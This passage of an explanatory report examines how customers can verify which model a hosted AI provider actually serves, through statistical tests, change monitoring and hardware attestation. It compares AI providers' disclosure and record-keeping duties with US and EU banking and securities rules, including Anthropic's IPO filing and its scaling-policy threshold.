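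Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic about software-only checks. They trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores of the original and reduced-precision models were mostly too close to tell them apart. Checking for word-for-word matches would have failed even an honest provider, because the answers from commercial services never all matched those from a local copy, even with the temperature at zero. The kernel test lost nearly all its statistical power when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version.

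Much of this pessimism has survived later work, and *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adds a reason for it. Honest providers run the same model with different default temperatures, system prompts, and penalties that discourage repetition. The model's developer may do so too, and a test that tolerated no such penalties would have flagged the developer's own endpoint for one of the two models in the study. The company therefore recalibrated the two earlier tests to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to a cheaper model.

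The company's own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, which accounts for most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely for the advertised model. On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, for under 16 cents in API charges.

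When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method detected it 69% of the time if the substitute's answers came from one company's servers, but never if they came from the developer's own platform. The results come from the company that built the method and cover only two advertised models. Still, they suggest that an outsider can now detect partial substitution by a clearly different model, though not reliably by a closely related one.

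### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their main commercial models, so customers have no independent copy to compare with. A customer that buys from a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) takes this approach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, by fixing the provider for each reference model and turning off automatic rerouting. IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, can also estimate the fraction of a reseller's traffic that goes to a substitute model, if the tester already has samples from that model. Both methods depend on the reference route serving the advertised model.

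A customer that buys directly from the developer can only compare the service with how it behaved earlier. This can reveal a change, but it cannot show that the model was the advertised one to begin with. If a provider had substituted a cheaper model before January and kept it, the service would still pass the insurer's June test.

The cheapest form of this comparison uses token probabilities, where the provider returns them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the leading candidates. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate, so they compare averages over many requests. In tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146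 for the kernel test.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although at the average rate for all providers they would have shown about six. This is some evidence that OpenAI's snapshots were stable, though the researchers counted only large and abrupt shifts. Nobody outside the companies could confirm what happened. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

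The method requires token probabilities, which providers can withhold. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also hinder the method unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which made each one-token check more expensive.

A follow-up by the same group needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If their scores differ by $\Delta$, the leading token's probability at temperature $T$, ignoring all other tokens, is

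$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose a slight change in the weights moves $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. An endpoint that used to return each of two words about half the time now almost always returns the same one, so a handful of requests is enough to detect the change.

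The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They could match one change to a public announcement that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to another with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

This method works less well on the leading closed models. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tested, but they excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The method also needs a temperature near zero, and the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting. When a provider hides the reasoning a model does before answering, the customer never sees the first token.

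In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses ordinary prompts to detect changes in a hosted model. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, compares the answers with a baseline, and combines the result with those of earlier checks to limit false alarms. In trials on their own servers, it detected a new model version, a new serving program and a reduction in numerical precision to 8 bits at the first check after each change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

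They also monitored several companies that served Kimi K2, an open-weight model. In November 2025, the endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, never changed, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check. In December, the system flagged a change at another company, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to a different hardware supplier. The test alone could not have identified the cause, because it cannot distinguish new hardware from new weights. DeepInfra's alarms are hard to interpret for the same reason. They may reflect many separate changes, or a service that sends requests to a constantly changing mix of machines.

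A hosted model's behaviour can change substantially even when the provider keeps its promise not to change the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model from the 4.6 generation, using a model name that Anthropic describes as fixed. In June, with reasoning set to low, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated trials. In later trials with the same name and setting, it never did. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. The most likely explanation is a change in the serving software, which Anthropic says can cause "minor differences", though this difference would matter to anyone who relied on the model's reasoning. The study recommends recording the date of every test along with the model's name, and repeating a few fixed questions to detect changes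 in behaviour.

Customers also need to take care when they test a model through an alias, a name that the provider can reassign to a different version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under an alias, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But neither they nor the other researchers reviewed in the paper stated the smallest change their tests could detect, and without that figure a customer can learn very little from a result of "no change".

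All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that could recognise them could answer them with the advertised model and all other requests with a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts for this reason, but they have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. Nothing suggests that the large developers cheat in this way. The tests remain useful to customers mainly worried about accidents or unannounced updates, because a provider that isn't trying to hide a change has no reason to treat test requests differently.

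### Hardware attestation

Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on sampling answers. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts inside it, the hardware computes a short code (a hash), called a measurement, that changes if any bit of the program or the weights changes. The hardware then signs the measurement with a secret key tied to the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

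The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If both are correct, and the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the sealed area, its requests are going to that program and those weights. The customer no longer has to trust the provider's account of what is running, but it must trust the manufacturer. The hardware must also withstand attacks by whoever has physical access to the machine, which is the provider or its data centre.

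Anyone can compute the expected measurement for an open-weight model from its published files, but only the provider can do this for a closed model. With a closed model, the insurer could still check that the measurement was the same in June as in January, which is close to what a provider promises when it offers a snapshot. The insurer would have to trust the provider that the measurement belonged to the advertised model, unless an auditor with inside access had confirmed it.

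An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If the router, the hidden instructions or the filters run elsewhere, the provider can change them without affecting the measurement. An attestation also does not show that a model is accurate, fair or safe, since a seriously flawed model gets a valid signature too. The software affected by Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could have received a valid attestation, but the signed record would have helped to establish when it went into service.

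The protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with eight billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 processor, with and without the protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
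| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

Providers usually serve many requests at once, so the last row matters most for their costs. A large model spread over many processors might lose more, but this experiment did not test one.

NVIDIA builds the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell processors. Microsoft has rented out machines with protected H100s through Azure since 2024. That year Apple also announced Private Cloud Compute, which applies a similar principle to the servers behind its own AI features. But a customer cannot add attestation to someone else's service. The provider has to run the model on suitable hardware, pass on the signed measurements, and publish enough of its software for outsiders to know what a measurement stands for. Cai and colleagues consider the need for the provider to cooperate the main obstacle.

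Alternatively, a provider can use cryptography to prove that a particular answer came from a particular model, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip manufacturer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for the insurer's live product, and the method also requires the provider to take part.

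## Disclosure: what banks and AI providers must publish

Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs both need the provider's cooperation. A government can compel some cooperation by law, most simply by requiring companies to publish information. The United States has required banks to do so since the 1860s, and *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, calls financial accounting "an obvious referent" for AI. But banks publish a great deal about their finances and very little about how they make decisions, which is closer to what the customer of a hosted model wants to know.

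### What a US bank publishes

Every insured US commercial bank files a Call Report each quarter, containing a balance sheet, an income statement and detailed schedules that show, for example, the value of loans 90 days overdue. The deadline is 30 days after the quarter ends, or 35 for some banks with foreign offices, according to the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026). The chief financial officer signs the report and two or three directors attest to it, according to the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income*. Anyone can look up a bank's figures on a website run by the FFIEC, the council through which the federal bank agencies agree on common forms.

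Larger banks must also have an external auditor test their accounts every year. The threshold was $500 million in assets for many years, but the FDIC (2025) raised a range of its thresholds to account for inflation, effective January 2026, so some smaller banks may no longer need an external audit.

A bank or parent company with listed shares also reports to investors. It files annual and quarterly reports, usually with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It also has four business days to report certain events, such as a change of auditor or a serious cyberattack.

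The largest banks publish a further set of figures on risk and capital, called Pillar 3 disclosures. The name comes from the standards of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. The other two pillars of those standards are minimum capital and supervisory review. The standards bind banks only once a country or the EU adopts them. US rules have generally applied Pillar 3 to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, while the EU applies it to nearly all banks but requires less disclosure from small ones.

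| Disclosure | Main readers | Who checks it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | Regulators, analysts, researchers, other banks | The agencies' software and examiners | Daily fines, and prison for deliberate fraud |
| Audited accounts | Shareholders, lenders, regulators | An independent accounting firm | Lawsuits, and penalties for the bank and the auditor |
| Securities filings | Investors | The auditor, for the annual accounts; SEC staff, at least once every three years | SEC penalties, investor lawsuits, and prison for executives who wilfully certify a false report |
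| Pillar 3 | Bondholders, rating agencies, analysts | Senior managers attest; supervisors can challenge the figures | Supervisory action; in the EU, fines of up to 10% of annual turnover |

eCFR's *Assessment of penalties* sets out three tiers of fines for bad Call Reports from banks that the FDIC supervises. The agency can fine a bank for each day an error goes uncorrected, even if it was an honest mistake. The top tier is for banks that knew a report was false or were reckless about it. For national banks, the U.S. Code limits the top-tier fine to $1 million or 1% of total assets per day, whichever is less, before adjustment for inflation. For savings associations, which specialise in mortgages, the FDIC had raised the dollar limit to $2,513,215 by 2025. A savings association with $10 billion in assets would therefore face at most about $2.5 million a day, since that is less than 1% of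 its assets ($100 million).

### Finances in standard units

Analysts can compare thousands of banks because every item in a Call Report has a fixed definition and code. Accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles, and Pillar 3 has its own standard ratios. The best known divides a bank's highest-quality capital (common equity tier 1, or CET1) by its assets, after multiplying each type of asset $A_j$ by a weight $w_j$ for its riskiness:

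$$\text{CET1 ratio} = \frac{\text{CET1 capital}}{\sum_j w_j A_j}$$

Suppose a bank has $13 billion of this capital. It holds $100 billion of company loans weighted at 100%, $60 billion of mortgages at 50% and $40 billion of government bonds at 0%. Its weighted assets are $130 billion, so its ratio is 10%. If regulators cut the mortgage weight to 35%, the ratio would rise to 10.7% although nothing about the bank had changed. The ratio is a convention, and it is useful because many banks follow it.

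Supervisors allow some large banks to estimate risk with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked a group of these banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. The models differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction for the outliers.

Under Pillar 3 of the Basel standards, a bank that uses its own estimates of default risk publishes the default rate it predicted for each group of borrowers alongside the actual rate. If the bank predicted that 1% would default and 3% did, outsiders can tell that the model was wrong without knowing how it works. They can do this because default has an agreed definition, broadly that a borrower is 90 days late or unlikely to pay in full. An AI model that summarizes insurance complaints can't be checked in the same way, because there is no equivalent definition of a bad summary.

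These models estimate how much capital the bank needs. A bank does not have to publish the model that approves or rejects a loan, or tell the public when it replaces one, so its public reports contain almost no information about whether its lending model changed in a given period. In the United States, a rejected applicant can get the main reasons for the decision, but not the model or its error rate.

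Even when a bank publishes good financial figures, the people who need them can miss the danger. In November 2022 the parent of Silicon Valley Bank reported that bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth about $16 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap roughly equal to all of its shareholders' equity. But its CET1 ratio was about 12%, because the rules excluded that loss. A few investors noticed and bet against the shares. Most uninsured depositors kept their money in the bank until March 2023, when it collapsed in a two-day run.

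### What AI providers publish

Large AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model. It describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran and some of the results, and it can exceed 200 pages. Each developer largely chooses its own tests and settings, so two cards may not be comparable. A card also describes a model only around the time of its release. When Anthropic's servers corrupted some answers in August 2025, the cards for the affected models would not have helped a customer notice.

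The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of document. Article 53 obliges the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes large language models, to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the policy on acceptable use
- its release date and how the provider distributes it
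- its architecture and number of weights
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected them.

The documentation must give the customer a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, but the annex does not require any test scores. It also doesn't mention hidden instructions or numerical precision, so a provider could change both without making any of the required information untrue. The provider can give the documentation to customers privately and may withhold trade secrets, which could include the number of weights. The Act uses "provider" mainly for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so a gateway that only resells access may not have to give its customers this documentation.

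A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories fill in a standard form that separates information for customers from information for regulators. They also promise to answer customers' requests for further information within 14 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined, but Article 53 still applies to it.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. When one of them releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. A developer can put all this in its system card, so part of the card is now legally required. The law defines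 a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the insurer's worsening summaries are far below that threshold.

Amendments in 2026 made New York's RAISE Act similar to the California law. The act also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers and state-chartered banks.

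| Requirement | Who receives the information | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to fine since August 2, 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
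| EU Code of Practice | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | None of its own | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The public | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these laws requires an independent firm to check the documents before customers read them. The European Commission can demand a provider's documentation, and California's attorney general can sue over false statements about catastrophic risk, but customers would normally have to trust that the documents are accurate.

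### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers disclose. It has 100 questions about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each question its disclosures answer well enough. In the first edition in 2023, the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

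*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies probably cut back less than the fall in the average suggests, because the 2025 edition revised the questions and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. Yet the range of scores supports the conclusion in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

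In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about data, labour and computing power. This may be because business customers ask for this information, but with only four companies in the group, one of them IBM, the pattern could have other causes.

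The scores have limits for a customer choosing a model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. The index gives credit for disclosure, so a score of 95 doesn't mean anyone has verified 95 claims. It also covers only one model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer models.

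### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and so came under the same securities laws as a listed bank. A company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the US public, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The filing is about 240,000 words long, of which 69,800 concern risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

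Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amended version on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. These figures can help the insurer judge whether its supplier is likely to stay in business. Like a bank's accounts, they follow common rules and describe the company's finances.

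The filing also contains a statement about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to reach twice the baseline rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{progress in a year}}{\text{progress in a year at the baseline rate}} \ge 2$$

The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. In a second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

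Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of the filing. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 the company added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it announced its determination and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

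Zinner could make this comparison because the SEC keeps a dated public copy of each version, and Anthropic cannot edit those copies. A provider can rewrite its own documentation pages at any time, and a customer who did not save the old text may be unable to prove what it said.

The legal consequences of a false statement are also more serious in a registration statement than on a company's blog. People who buy the shares can sue over a materially false statement, and the company has few defences. Calling a claim an opinion or expectation doesn't fully protect the company, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. This liability gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the determination. According to the first page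 of the S-1, the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. The auditors' opinion covers the annual accounts, not forecasts about AI research.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, checked some of the earlier evidence using the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Readers can't assess the November determination in the same way. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models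 it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

This gives the insurer very little information about its own service. The insurer might infer from the determination that new models will keep arriving quickly, and old ones retiring, but the determination has no information about the snapshot that summarises complaints. Securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A hidden instruction that makes one model slightly worse at one task will almost never qualify, and the SEC's list of events that companies must report within four business days has no item for a change to a product. Only people who traded the shares can sue over misleading filings, so the insurer would have no claim under these rules merely because it relied on Claude.

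Chakravorti argues that the prospectus describes AI's dangers only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else, based partly on a register of AI risks he created. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. A customer would learn more from his proposed statement than from the prospectus, especially if it covered who checks the AI's work and whether they have time. But the customer would still need figures for the model it uses. Liability can also discourage openness. Anthropic warns investors that opponents may use its public statements about AI risks against it in court, which gives any company in its position a reason to make fewer of them.

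### Disclosure without common measures

A sceptic could say that nobody learns anything from most of this paperwork. If each provider picks its own tests and no outsider repeats them, customers can't compare providers or catch a false claim. They may even trust a provider more because its system card is long. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is less precise than it sounds, because there is no agreed unit of AI progress. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether 1.97 is really below 2.

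The history of bank reporting suggests that common measures and checking can come later. National banks at first reported on dates that they knew in advance, so they could tidy up their books for the day. In 1869 Congress let the Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the OCC, call for reports as of a past date of his choice. The name "Call Report" comes from that practice. (Today's reports have fixed dates again, and some banks still shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter.)

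Listed companies went through a similar process. According to NTIA, the stock market crash of 1929 led to the first reporting and audit requirements for public companies. In 1973, the SEC recognised the private body that now sets accounting standards. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Companies therefore published accounts for decades before the present system of standards and inspection was complete, and investors presumably got some value from those accounts.

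Several groups that commented to NTIA want to copy parts of this system for AI, including a board to oversee auditors and a yearly audit of how AI companies manage risk. PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms, recommended financial reporting as the "gold standard". PwC would probably earn money from such audits, but NTIA also considers the financial system relatively effective.

Current AI disclosures are a poor basis for choosing a provider, but even unchecked disclosure has some value. METR could say that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration only because Anthropic had published a claim to compare with its private figures. The banking precedent, however, supports compulsory reporting much more than voluntary reporting. National banks had to report from the start, and government examiners could inspect their books. The Transparency Index has no such powers, and its average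 score fell after two years of published rankings.

Banks began by disclosing things that are easy to count, such as loans, deposits and cash. AI providers could start with the share of requests that failed, the share that filters blocked and the share that ran at reduced precision. These all have obvious units, and a regulator could define them once for every provider. A common measure of answer quality would be much harder to agree on, because quality depends on the customer's task.

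## Records: reconstructing a past decision

To find out why a bank turned down a loan application 18 months ago, the applicant or an examiner needs a record, meaning something that lets another person establish later who did what and on what basis. Published totals would not explain an individual decision. A log entry showing that the bank's software called a model at 14:03 and got a reply is a poor record because it leaves out the basis for the decision.

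### What banks and securities firms must keep

US anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep certain records for five years. eCFR's *Nature of records and retention period*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, adds that a bank must be able to retrieve them within a reasonable time. If a bank doesn't normally make a required record, it must write one. eCFR's *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* requires a bank to record the borrower's name and address, the amount, the purpose and the date for most loans above $10,000 that are not secured by real estate. An investigator can use these records to trace the money, but not to learn why the bank agreed to lend.

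Regulation B covers more of the reasoning behind a decision. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 statute against discrimination in lending, and applies to banks and other lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes it with official comments. According to the CFPB's *Record retention*, a lender must keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, and a copy of the decision and the reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For business credit the period is usually 12 months, and it can be as short as 60 days for larger businesses that don't ask for the reasons. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the file until the matter ends. Applicants have five years to sue, so a cautious lender may keep its files longer.

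Under one of the official comments, a lender may keep only the application items it entered into a computer system, if the system decides mechanically from those items alone. Anyone who has the items and a scorecard can calculate the score again, but the items are a poor record of a hosted model's decision, because the model's answers vary and the provider may later withdraw it.

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. It doesn't govern a bank's lending, although many banking groups own a broker-dealer. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires firms to keep their main ledgers for six years and their business communications, including internal memos, for three years. Firms must keep both easily accessible for the first two years.

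| Rule | Who must keep records | Main contents | Period | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Banks and other financial institutions | Specified transactions | 5 years | Retrievable within a reasonable time |
| Regulation B | Banks and other lenders | Applications, information used, decisions and reasons | 25 months; usually 12 for business credit | Originals or accurate copies |
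| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Ledgers, communications, agreements and manuals | Mostly 3 or 6 years | Unalterable, or with a complete audit trail |

Rule 17a-4 is the strictest of the three about format. A broker-dealer that keeps electronic records must either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to re-create the original. The SEC added the second option in amendments published in the Federal Register (2022). Unalterable storage is easier for an outsider to trust, but the firm can't correct a mistake in place or remove data early. An audit trail allows both, but the software that keeps it must be reliable.

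One of the rule's smaller provisions would suit hosted models well. A broker-dealer must keep every version of its compliance manual until three years after it stops using the manual. A bank's instructions to a model serve a similar purpose, and programmers may edit them every week.

The other provision concerns computer systems that have changed. Broker-dealers produce reports to spot unusual activity in customers' accounts, and must either keep them for 18 months or be able to generate them again on request. If the system has changed and can only produce a report in a new format, the firm must attach an explanation of each change that affected the report. If the system can't produce the report at all, the firm must provide the parameters it used at the time and say how often it ran the report. The SEC therefore accepts that a firm may be unable to rerun an old system, as long as it can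 explain how the system was set up.

### Why a lender must give reasons

A lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reports that the CFPB justifies these notices as a way to discourage discrimination and help applicants understand the decision. A specific reason also lets an applicant catch an error. For example, if the bank's reason is low income, she can check the figure against her payslips. She would have nothing to check if the bank said only that she failed to reach a qualifying score, which Regulation B treats as insufficient.

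The reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. The official comments use the age of a car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule requires much less than a full explanation of a model, but it is still hard to meet if nobody can tell which factors mattered.

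In May 2022, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In a second circular, later printed in the Federal Register, the agency said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate (CFPB, 2024).

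CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which also explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, says that the agency issued a new circular to the same effect in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed, and his summary closely resembles the 2022 circular. Either way, the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so the CFPB cannot cancel it by withdrawing guidance.

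The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, none of which concerns record-keeping or the reasons lenders give for rejections. One removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. Individual files may now matter more under the regulation, because a rejected applicant has to show that the lender treated her differently, and unequal outcomes alone won't establish that.

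A lender's files should also show where each piece of information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that when a lender refuses an applicant after checking her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender got that history. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report. A bank whose software gathers documents for a hosted model therefore needs to record each document's source.

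European applicants have related rights. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, a consumer can also ask a lender to explain an automated assessment and to have a person review it.

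### Logs and version numbers in AI rules

The EU's AI Act has separate record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit underwriting, as Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) note in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and substantial modifications. The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It therefore doesn't expressly require a credit system's logs to include the model version, although tracing a modification would be difficult without it.

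Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them with the documentation that EU financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer. Six months would be too short to reconstruct the decision on the applicant refused 18 months ago.

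A bank that builds its own credit system on a hosted model can be both the developer and the user of that system. The company that serves the model doesn't take on the Article 19 duties just because a customer builds such a system. The bank has to keep its own logs, but it doesn't control the provider's routing records or hidden instructions. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need, which gives the bank some basis for asking the provider for more of both.

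These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for credit assessment and most other high-risk uses.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, gives more specific advice in its 2026 oversight report. It suggests that firms using generative AI consider storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version they used and when. The advice isn't binding and isn't addressed to banks' lending departments, but Rule 17a-4 may already cover some of the material. If a broker emails a client text that a model wrote, the firm has to keep the email like any other.

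From January 1, 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires version records for automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on financial and lending services. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that expressly include loan servicing and debt collection. Both developers and the organisations that use their systems must keep records for at least three years to show that they have complied, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

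Under the act, developers' records must include version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates, while users' records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the user must describe the system's role to the consumer and explain how to request more information. That information includes the system's name, its developer and any version number, but only as far as the developer has supplied them. A lender that sends a notice under federal credit law doesn't have to send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

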